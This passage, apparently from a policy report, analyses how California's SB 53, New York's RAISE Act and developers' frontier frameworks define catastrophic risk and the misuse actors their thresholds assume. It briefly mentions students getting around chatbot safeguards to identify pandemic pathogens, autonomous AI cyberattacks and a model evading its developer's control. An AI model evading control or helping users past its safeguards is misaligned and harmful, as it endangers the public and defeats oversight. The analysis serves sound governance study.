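These duties concern "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or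 evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not specify the skill, money, group size or intent of anyone who might misuse the model, although the act's opening findings refer to "malicious uses". The harm threshold excludes some attackers indirectly, because the deaths or damage must come from a single incident. The July 2025 draft, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, required more than 100 victims but also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". Someone who used a model to poison ten people in each of twelve linked attacks could have met that test, but under the final text none of the twelve attacks would be large enough.

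A risk also has to be foreseeable and material, so to judge it a developer must assume something about who will use the model. The act does not require the developer to write that assumption down.

### Three readings of "expert-level assistance"

The phrase "expert-level assistance" could mean help as good as an expert would give, whoever receives it. It could also mean help advanced enough to be useful to an expert, or help that lets anyone perform like one. Each meaning would require a different test.

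The earlier invented example shows how much they differ. In it, a model raises the biology graduate's chance of success from 5% to 25% and the specialist's from 60% to 65%. The table uses the same threshold as that example, 10 percentage points, for a significant gain, although SB 53 sets no such number.

| Meaning of "expert-level assistance" | What the developer measures | The biology graduate | The specialist |
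|---|---|---|---|
| Help as good as an expert's | The standard of the model's answers | Covered if the answers are good enough | Covered if the answers are good enough |
| Help useful to an expert | How much experts gain | Not relevant | Not covered: a gain of 5 points |
| Help that lets anyone perform like an expert | Whether non-experts reach an expert's success rate | Not covered: 25% is far below 60% | Not relevant: already an expert |

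If the phrase refers to the quality of the help, the success rates are not enough, and somebody has to grade the model's answers. Graders might find them as good as a specialist's even though three in four graduates still fail in the lab. If the phrase refers to help for experts, the graduate's fivefold improvement is irrelevant. If it refers to performing like an expert, the model falls short, because it closes only 20 of the 55 percentage points between the graduate and the unaided specialist.

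The wording favours the first meaning. "Expert-level" describes the assistance, and the act then states what the assistance is for, not whom it helps. Legislators worried only about experts could have written "assistance to experts". The third meaning would need some reference to what the recipient can do afterwards, and there is none. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which weighs against the two narrower meanings.

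Most legislative analyses support the same interpretation. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that each of the listed capabilities "would have required expert-level knowledge" before frontier models existed. A search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a model could combine that information and guide the user through making one. The committee seems to be describing help as good as an expert's, since the model supplies knowledge that once had to come from an expert.

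The committee was mostly concerned about people who are not experts. It warned about "untrained malicious actors" and described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students tested whether chatbots could help people without specialised training cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had got around the chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens. Nobody tried to make anything, so the exercise is evidence only about finding information. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had also reported growing evidence of CBRN risks "for novices". *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, quoted that passage in support of SB 53.

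This history makes it very unlikely that the legislature meant only help for experts. It gives some support to a second reading, help that lets anyone perform like an expert, because the committee feared roughly that. But the committee's own example was a "previously unknown pathogen", and developers such as OpenAI have usually linked new threats to experts. Of the three meanings, only help as good as an expert's covers both an untrained attacker and a scientist designing something new.

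A weakness of this meaning is that a model could give excellent advice that nobody can use. Gupta and colleagues' study of an Amazon model found something close to this, with expert-level instruction in four domains but material uplift for non-experts in only one. The rest of SB 53's definition partly addresses the problem by also requiring a material risk that the model contributes to mass casualties, which depends on whether real people could act on its advice. The graduate's 20 points and the specialist's 5 are therefore both relevant to that risk, but the act gives no guidance on which matters more.

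The act also does not specify how skilled an expert the model has to match, or how often. A new PhD and the head of a national laboratory are both experts, and a model might match the first on most questions and the second on very few.

### Cyberattacks and human oversight

The cyberattack clause covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls this an "autonomous cyberattack", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as an attack without meaningful human intervention.

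A novice who directs an attack may therefore fall outside the definition. Suppose someone with no training asks a model for malicious code, runs it, reports the errors and follows the model's corrections until a power grid fails. The damage could exceed $1 billion, and the person could have achieved nothing without the model, but a human was in charge throughout. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 post from disclose.io, a project that works to protect security researchers, concludes that a security test directed by a human is "plainly outside" the same clause. The same reasoning applies to a criminal who directs an attack.

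An earlier version of the bill would have covered novices. In July 2025 its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, with no condition about human involvement. By September the word "assist" was gone, and the condition about oversight applied to cyberattacks. In both months the committee gave the same explanation, that launching a large attack had once required "the acumen of a skilled computer scientist". That is a reason to worry about unskilled people getting help, which the final clause mostly leaves out. The act's findings still refer to "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", which is much broader than what the clause covers.

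Which attacks the act covers depends heavily on the word "meaningful", which it does not define. A novice who tells an AI agent to attack a bank and then leaves it running unattended is probably not overseeing it. It is less clear whether a novice who approves every step without understanding any of them is providing meaningful oversight. If a court decided that such approval was not meaningful, the attacker's skill would matter after all and, unusually, a beginner's attack would be more likely to count than the same attack by a professional team. Disclose.io's post notes that in authorised testing, too, an automated scanner may have no meaningful oversight while it runs, even when a professional has set it up.

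The gap should shrink as models carry out more of an attack by themselves. For now, a developer can set a threshold for how much its model helps human hackers, but SB 53's definition does not clearly require one.

### Publicly accessible information as a partial baseline

SB 53 does not count risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (the act's term for a general-purpose model). The Assembly committee listed this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. It also fits the advice of Newsom's expert group to concentrate on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines.

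The exclusion settles one disputed question about baselines by not counting other foundation models as public sources. In the invented example, a developer could report a smaller gain because a rival's free model already helped the graduate. Under this exclusion, it could not dismiss its own model's answers because the rival's model gives them too. SB 53 is stricter on this point than SB 1047, which ruled out only other models large enough for the bill to cover. The developer might still try the argument elsewhere, by claiming that its model did not "materially contribute" to an attack that the rival's model would have made possible anyway.

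The baseline is only partial because the exclusion compares information, whereas uplift compares what a person can achieve. Suppose the graduate improves from 5% to 25% because the model finds the right pages in public textbooks and explains them. The gain is real, but the developer could argue that the risk does not count because each piece of information was already available. If the specialist gains 5 points from a technique that nobody has published, the exclusion does not apply. The exclusion could therefore remove some of the help to novices that worried the committee, while still counting help that mainly benefits experts.

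How often SB 53's exclusion for public information applies depends on the words "substantially similar form". A model that copies out a published protocol gives the information in the same form. A model that combines forty papers into one plan, adapts it to the equipment in a user's garage and works out why the last attempt failed gives help that no public source does. The committee's contrast between a search engine and a model that guides the user suggests that the law should still cover this help. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's condition that the information be accessible to an "ordinary person", so an obscure journal article may be enough for the exclusion to apply.

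If someone posts a model's answer on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so the exclusion could cover more information as people publish more AI-written text. The act does not address this.

### The developer's own thresholds

Section 22757.12 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the act's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. One is "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the thresholds may have several tiers.

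The developer decides which potential misusers, if any, its thresholds describe. It could set one threshold for people with a science degree and another for state programmes, or a single threshold that mentions nobody. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but the act does not specify which ones, and no state agency has to approve the framework.

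The act does make the developer's choice binding. If a company promises in its framework to run tests on people with undergraduate biology degrees and recruits philosophy students instead, it has violated the framework and may face a penalty. A promise only to consider "malicious actors" is much harder to break. The duty to comply may therefore discourage companies from including the detail that would let outsiders check a threshold. The act doesn't reward precision, though some companies may decide that a precise framework is worth the legal risk because customers and researchers trust it more.

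A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Changing a threshold to refer to experts instead of novices would surely be material. But the developer doesn't have to give notice before making the change, and the justification doesn't have to convince anyone. The developer could make the change after seeing a worrying test result, release the model and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

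Other provisions make this riskier for the company. When it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A claim that a model gives attackers no significant help could be misleading if the company had tested it only with specialists. The act also protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General, so one who knew that the company had picked convenient test subjects could come forward.

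Outsiders may still see little of the reasoning. Developers can redact details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. The final act omits the July draft's requirements for a description "in specific detail", an account of how far outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments, and yearly independent audits from 2030.

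Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require developers to reduce the risks they find. The objection is right in that SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A developer must follow the safeguards in its framework, but it chooses both those safeguards and the threshold that triggers them.

### Penalties and the yearly review

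A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

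Section 22757.14 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the act covers. The section does not list "catastrophic risk", so the department has no duty to review whether "expert-level assistance" is still the right phrase in that definition or whether its cyberattack clause leaves out too much.

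The department must also consider whether people other than the developer can verify these definitions. The same test would be useful for descriptions of threat actors, since an outsider can check a company's revenue much more easily than what it means by "novice". The legislature can amend any part of the act, but the act requires regular advice only on who has to comply.

### The RAISE Act that Hochul signed

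New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The bill's sponsors had some of the same people in mind as California's legislators. The New York State Senate press release *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, from one of the sponsors, warned about models becoming able to help novices, though the bill itself did not use that word.

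The act's central term was "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer's model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, either through a CBRN weapon or through criminal conduct by the model with "no meaningful human intervention". The CBRN part did not require expert-level help, and the act did not exclude public information, so simple help that let a beginner succeed could count. Much like California's, the clause on criminal conduct did not cover a hacker who stayed in control of the model.

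An earlier version of the bill, S6953-A, came close to defining uplift in law. It held a developer responsible for harm by a human only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely for the actor to inflict such harm". This test compares what the attacker could do with and without the developer's help. It would also have covered help that saved a specialist a year of work without changing the chance of success, because the harm would have been easier to inflict.

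The version that Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dropped that wording and set three conditions for harm caused by a human. The conditions were that the developer's activities were "a substantial factor" in the harm, that the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and that the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through better design, security or safety measures.

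The invented example suggests how the first condition might apply to graduates and specialists. Of every 100 graduates who try the task with the model, 25 succeed. Assuming the model never causes anyone to fail, 5 of those would have succeeded without it and 20, or 80%, needed it. Among specialists, 5 of 65 successes, about 8%, needed the model. A court would not decide by this arithmetic alone, but it could more easily call the model a substantial factor in a graduate's attack than in a specialist's.

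The second condition is harder to apply because the act did not specify whether to consider one user or all of them. If a million graduates use a model, a developer might foresee that one of them will try to build a weapon, even though any particular user is extremely unlikely to attack. A strict reading of "probable consequence" could have excluded most rare attacks, including those that would kill the most people.

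The signed act also required developers to describe protections against unauthorised access and misuse, "including by sophisticated actors". It did not define the phrase, which could cover a criminal gang or an intelligence agency. The word "including" meant that less sophisticated attackers counted too.

The developer would still have chosen whom to test, but New York would have had more ways to challenge that choice than California. The act prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to describe their testing procedure in detail and keep records that would allow a third party to replicate it. Replicating a study of human participants requires knowing roughly who they were, so the records would probably have had to include the participants' training. The Attorney General could have demanded the safety protocol with only the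 redactions that federal law required, asked a court to stop a violation, and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer that had left novices out of its tests might have had to defend that decision in court.

### The March 2026 amendment

Hochul signed the act only after agreeing to changes that the legislature would then pass in a second bill, known as a "chapter amendment". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's law before reaching a compromise with Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul wrote that she was signing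 "on the basis of this agreement". She signed the second bill, S8828, on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

The amended law is fairly close to the replacement she had threatened. The amendment, as worded in its Assembly companion on the New York State Senate's website, repeals the original article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including "expert-level assistance", the condition about human oversight and the exclusion for public information. New York's law therefore has the same three possible meanings and the same gap for novice hackers.

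| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | "Expert-level assistance" | Any help that "materially enabled" the harm | "Expert-level assistance" |
| Person helped | Not specified | Not specified, but that person's conduct had to be foreseeable | Not specified |
| Cyberattack directed by a human | Probably outside | Probably outside | Probably outside |
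| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Public information | Excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Attackers in security rules | "Internal or external parties" | "Sophisticated actors", among others | "Internal or external parties" |
| Release of a dangerous model | No general ban | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

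In the biology graduate's case, the amendment narrows the law in two ways. Basic help no longer counts, because help must now reach an expert's standard, and the developer can argue that the information was already public. The amendment also broadens the law by lowering the required number of victims, so an attack that injured 60 people would now be large enough to count.

The state also lost its best means of questioning which actors a developer chose to plan for. The amended act no longer bans releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, requires developers to keep test records detailed enough to replicate the tests, or lets the Attorney General demand a nearly unredacted protocol. It also drops the reference to "sophisticated actors", which was vague but at least prevented a company from planning its security only around amateurs. Developers must now describe how they secure unreleased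 weights from "internal or external parties", a phrase too broad to identify any particular kind of actor.

In return, the amendment creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to implement the act. For this reason, MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) describes the same bill as an expansion. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of its costs. Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

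More important for defining actors, the office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Both states require frameworks to cover the same ten subjects, but New York's act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, and California's does not use those words. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical despite this difference. Based on New York's wording, the office could reasonably argue that a threshold about "malicious actors" is not detailed, and require each framework to state the skill, money, group size and baseline the developer assumes.

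The office can probably require developers to disclose what kind of misuser they assume in their tests. A rule that made them all assume the same one, such as a biology graduate, would be harder to defend and might exceed the office's power. The act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and has the developer define them, so a company could argue that the office was taking over a decision the legislature had given to developers.

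The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report with any recommended updates to the act. Unlike the review by California's Department of Technology, the report can cover every definition, including the one that now depends on "expert-level assistance".

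## What developers wrote once the laws applied, December 2025 to July 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and left each large developer to decide whose abilities its thresholds refer to. Most developers kept the descriptions they already had. OpenAI copied the EU Code's phrase "malicious actors" into its definitions of risk but used its own categories, novices and experts, to set its thresholds. Anthropic used the science graduate described in its voluntary policy, and xAI still named nobody. Anthropic also rewrote the upper tier of its voluntary policy twice in 2026, which raises the question of whether California's law requires a company to justify redefining an actor.

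### METR's example framework

METR revised its sample framework for an imaginary developer in November 2025, before any of these companies had published a document for SB 53. The revised version covers both SB 53 and the final EU Code, and a key shows which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

METR's sample repeats the Code's definitions of CBRN and cyber risk, including the phrase "malicious actors", but words its risk tiers differently. The CBRN tier covers a model whose "expert-level, interactive guidance" makes "non-experts" significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR told developers that these tiers were "not prescribed by the Code of Practice" and that they could adopt others. It said a developer might need several tiers, for example one for helping novices and one for helping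 experts.

This tier is defined by both the quality of the help, as in SB 53, and the person who receives it. It is narrower than the laws it is meant to satisfy. SB 53 counts incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so an attack that killed 60 people would be large enough for the act but too small for METR's tier. METR also left out radiological weapons, because it expected them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons, because a model cannot supply the material. SB 53 and the Code include both types of weapon. METR did not present the sample as good practice, and warned that it might not fully comply with either text.

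In its sample, METR measures the tier by comparing a model with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each taken precautions because their model might have crossed a similar threshold. METR presumes that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks has reached the tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. This method doesn't involve testing any non-experts, so it is practical for a developer that can't afford a trial with human participants. But the three companies had different people in mind: a science graduate, someone with a basic relevant background and an actor with few resources, so METR's "non-expert" is a mixture of all three.

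### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53. In its announcement, Anthropic said much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

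Anthropic kept its own actor tiers when it wrote for the law. In the March 2026 version, which Zhang quotes, the lower tier covers "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", wording its voluntary policy has used since 2024. The upper tier covers threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Zhang found no description of a cyber attacker.

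SB 53 changed the legal effect of the words. Departing from its voluntary policy would have hurt Anthropic's reputation, but breaking its compliance framework can now bring a penalty. California can therefore hold Anthropic to the description of the science graduate, even though the state did not write it.

SB 53 also seems to have influenced which risks Anthropic covers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that the February 2026 rewrite of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. But in July, Anthropic (2026) still listed all of these as subjects of its compliance framework, along with harmful manipulation, which the December announcement had not mentioned. SB 53 and the Code both name radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, so Anthropic could hardly drop them from that framework. Neither text mentions a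 science graduate or a team of experts, so Anthropic remained free to change those descriptions of possible misusers.

### OpenAI's compliance framework

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 and said that the existing Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new document is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires.

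The definitions of risk combine the two laws. OpenAI took its CBRN and cyber definitions almost word for word from the Code, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Its general definition of systemic risk borrows the scale of harm from SB 53 but mentions only "greater than 50 fatalities", where the act also counts serious injuries. (The figure is an example, so OpenAI has not necessarily excluded an attack that injures 60 people.)

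The tiers that OpenAI uses to make decisions describe people much more closely:

| Tier | Who gets help with CBRN weapons | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone; experts | Gives minimal advantage over public information, or "minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" |
| 2 | Novices, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
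| 3 | Experts, or nobody | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |

Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the two thresholds of the 2025 Preparedness Framework. Tier 1 mentions experts again, as OpenAI's 2023 framework did at its "medium" level, but the three tiers leave a gap. If a model raised a trained virologist's chance of producing a known virus from 60% to 95%, the risk would fit the definition that OpenAI copied from the Code, because the virologist could be malicious and the help is significant. But it would not fit Tier 2, which covers only novices, or Tier 3, which covers only new threats. That leaves Tier 1, where it is unclear whether "minor" applies to help given to experts, so a developer could read the tier as including any amount of help to experts with known weapons.

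OpenAI's framework does not use SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance", but its examples for Tier 2 come close. They describe information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet. A Tier 2 model would therefore probably give expert-level assistance, if the phrase has its most natural meaning of help as good as an expert's.

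OpenAI's baseline is stricter than SB 53's. If someone published a laboratory protocol online in 2024, the act would let a developer disregard the risk from a model that repeats it. OpenAI compares its models with what was available in 2021, so the same answer could count as uplift in Tier 2.

OpenAI added small organisations to its cyberattack thresholds, which had not included them in 2025. Tier 2 now covers a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks to larger operations. The phrase loosely indicates the group's size but not its skill or money. Tier 3 covers attacks that a model carries out without human intervention or from only a high-level goal. This roughly matches SB 53's cyber clause, which applies only where meaningful human oversight is lacking. A small gang that directs its own attack with a model's help would fit OpenAI's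 Tier 2 and the Code but probably not SB 53. OpenAI does not explain why it chose small organisations, so it is unclear whether the Code influenced the choice.

### Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a more rigorous version of the company's framework on 8 April. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to scenarios in which someone might cause them. These scenarios include both state and non-state actors and distinguish high from low skill. According to Zhang, the actors for CBRN weapons range from "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" to "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors". Meta's 2025 framework sorted people mainly by skill. The new one adds group size and resources but does not specify a level of education, a budget or a number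 of people. For cyberattacks, Meta refers to work that would take teams of human experts a month or more, which is a standard for the model's performance and not a description of the attacker.

Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published frameworks by 21 April 2026. Google DeepMind's latest at that date was still its September 2025 framework, which refers to "low to medium resourced actors". In it, Google DeepMind expected these actors to gain the most from a model's help with CBRN weapons, but thought them unlikely to be capable of theft at the level of RAND's OC3, the class of ten experienced professionals. A developer could conclude from this that it needs strong safeguards on use but only moderate protection against theft. That conclusion depends on skilled thieves keeping the model to themselves, because if they publish the weights, people with few resources can use the model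 without stealing it.

The latest Microsoft and Amazon frameworks in the survey date from February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law. Microsoft's gives a PhD in a related field as the standard for an expert and "STEM education" as an example of medium skill. This is more exact than the Frontier Model Forum's summary of its members' thresholds, which referred only to people with limited scientific expertise. Amazon's framework still refers to "a non-subject matter expert".

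xAI dated its new framework 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. Zhang found no description of an actor in it for either CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. This does not by itself breach the act, which requires a developer to describe its thresholds but not the people they concern.

| Company and document | How it describes actors | Actors for CBRN weapons | Actors for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
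| Anthropic, compliance framework, March 2026 version | Keeps its own tiers | People with basic technical backgrounds; moderately resourced, expert-backed teams | None |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Copies the Code's definitions and keeps its own tiers | "Malicious actors"; novices; experts | "Malicious actors"; small organisations |
| Meta, April 2026 | Keeps its own tiers | Low-, moderate- and high-skill actors, including small cells and well-resourced groups | None |
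| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Keeps its own tiers | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Well-resourced state actors |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Keeps its own tiers | Medium-skilled people; experts with PhDs | Low-skilled people up to well-resourced experts |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Keeps its own tiers | "A non-subject matter expert" | A moderately skilled actor |
| xAI, December 2025 | Names no actor | None | None |

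The laws seem to have led companies to publish more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but criticises the frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds and truly independent audits. There is little sign that the companies' descriptions of actors became more alike. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that companies have set their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification", and proposes common ones for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research.

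The companies could change so little partly because legislators had built on their earlier work. Williams and Freund point out that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. When a law requires a company to describe its thresholds, the company can easily comply by describing the ones it already has.

### How hard the attacker tries

Several companies also promise to test their models about as hard as a real attacker would. OpenAI aims to match "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", and Microsoft wants its effort to draw out a model's abilities to reflect the resources attackers have. These promises resemble the EU Code's rule that testers must at least match the misuse actors in their scenarios. Zhang argues that nobody can check such a promise when the company has barely described the attacker, because they can't tell, for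 example, how many attempts at a task a test should allow.

The number of attempts can change the result completely. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of producing a correct weapons protocol each time someone asks, and each attempt is independent. The chance of getting at least one correct protocol in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.98^*n*,

which is about 10% for five attempts and 87% for 100. A developer that assumes an impatient attacker with little money might allow five attempts and conclude that the model is fairly safe. One that assumes a year of work and a large budget might allow 100 and conclude the opposite.

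Skill matters here as well, because the attacker has to recognise the correct protocol. A virologist might pick it out of 100 answers in a day, while a novice might have to test them one by one in a laboratory and run out of money first. The label "low-resourced" suggests a small number of attempts but doesn't indicate whether the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one, and "novice" suggests a lack of skill but doesn't indicate the number of attempts. Magic, a small AI developer, came closer to specifying both in 2024, when its policy described a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power.

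### Anthropic's voluntary policy, versions 3.0 to 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In a footnote, the company declined to adopt "any specific statutory definition" of catastrophic risk and left definitions such as SB 53's to separate compliance frameworks. In the voluntary policy, the term refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but would be far too small to count under the policy. Despite this difference, in March 2026 Anthropic described the same people in the policy and in its SB 53 compliance framework.

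Version 3.0 divides the old CBRN thresholds into one for known chemical and biological weapons and one for new ones. The threshold for known weapons still refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, but its entry no longer mentions the one-year time limit, the lack of specialised expertise or the online resources of 2023, all of which version 2.0 set out in an appendix. It therefore defines the person less precisely than in 2024.

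The threshold for new weapons originally concerned moderately resourced state programmes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy changed this to threat actors, "for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A wealthy terrorist group that employed several biologists would clearly count under the new wording. Anthropic also raised the harm required to damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19", which made the threshold harder to reach.

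Anthropic revised this threshold again in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. It wrote in its change log that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, but most of it probably dates from the May revision. The threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons. To meet it, a model would have to enable a "well-resourced team" to design and deploy a weapon that the team could otherwise make only by recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

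Footnotes give examples for most of these terms. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. The small number of specialists might be hundreds of people. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

This is one of the most detailed descriptions of a misuse actor in any developer's framework. It covers skill, money, baseline and, loosely, group size, but sets no time limit. It also describes a specialist the team lacks. The current version therefore requires a developer to compare the model with a human expert, whereas version 3.0 referred to a model that could "significantly help" a team, which called for measuring uplift.

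Suppose, with invented figures, that a team working alone has a 5% chance of making a new weapon. Its chance rises to 25% with the model and 60% with a world-leading specialist. The model adds 20 percentage points, which could easily count as significant help. But the specialist would add 55, so the model is a poor substitute. It would probably cross version 3.0's threshold, if the weapon were destructive enough, but not version 3.4's.

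The lower scale of harm, by contrast, makes the threshold easier to cross. A model that fully replaced a specialist but could help make only a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the current threshold but not the one in version 3.0. It is therefore hard to say whether Anthropic made the threshold stricter or looser overall.

Anthropic also ties fewer commitments to the threshold than before. Williams and Freund note that it dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and turned its stronger security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. For new weapons, the company commits to protections that are at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4 and cover more uses, and to sharing likely threats and policy proposals with policymakers.

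The industry recommendations for new weapons in Anthropic's policy call for security roughly at RAND's SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers outside "a credible governance regime". Anthropic explains elsewhere in the policy that actors inside such a regime need not count as threats to each other's weights. Two rival laboratories might see each other as possible thieves today but stop once both are inside such a regime.

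### Whether a new actor is a material change

SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification for material changes to their frontier AI frameworks, which for Anthropic means only its compliance framework. The company can therefore change how its voluntary policy defines the actor who might misuse a model without triggering this requirement. If it copies the new wording into the compliance framework, the requirement may apply.

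Anthropic may have changed who the upper tier of its compliance framework covers. The tier's wording in the March 2026 framework matches version 3.0 of the company's voluntary policy, which appeared two months after the first compliance framework. Either Anthropic had already used that wording in the first framework, in December, and later copied it into the voluntary policy, or it changed the compliance framework in March. If it made the change in March, it added private teams with expert support to a tier that had probably covered only state programmes.

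The act has no test for whether such a change is material. A sensible test would be whether a model could cross the threshold under one wording but not the other. By that test, the change from helping a team to replacing a specialist would be material, as the invented team above shows. Removing the word "state" would also be material, because a model might greatly help a private group while adding little to a government programme with its own specialists.

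A company could respond that it had only clarified what it always meant. In April, Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research because readers could have understood "doubling the rate of progress" in two ways. It described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. That seems fair, because the company chose one of the two existing meanings. The same argument would be weak for the May revision of the biological threshold, which changed the comparison itself.

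Even if the change is material, the justification can be thin. Anthropic's stated reason for the May revision is that it better tracks the threat. This gives the company's aim but does not explain why replacing a specialist is a better test than helping a team, or which models the new wording would treat differently. Since SB 53 sets no standard for a justification, a sentence like this might be enough.

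OpenAI has promised to publish the reasons for material updates in a changelog within 30 days, the act's deadline. Its legal department oversees the process, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary both review material updates. But OpenAI does not define "material" either, so it is unclear whether a new definition of "novice" would qualify. No company appears to have publicly presented a change in the actor its framework describes as a material change under SB 53.

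### One model under different rules

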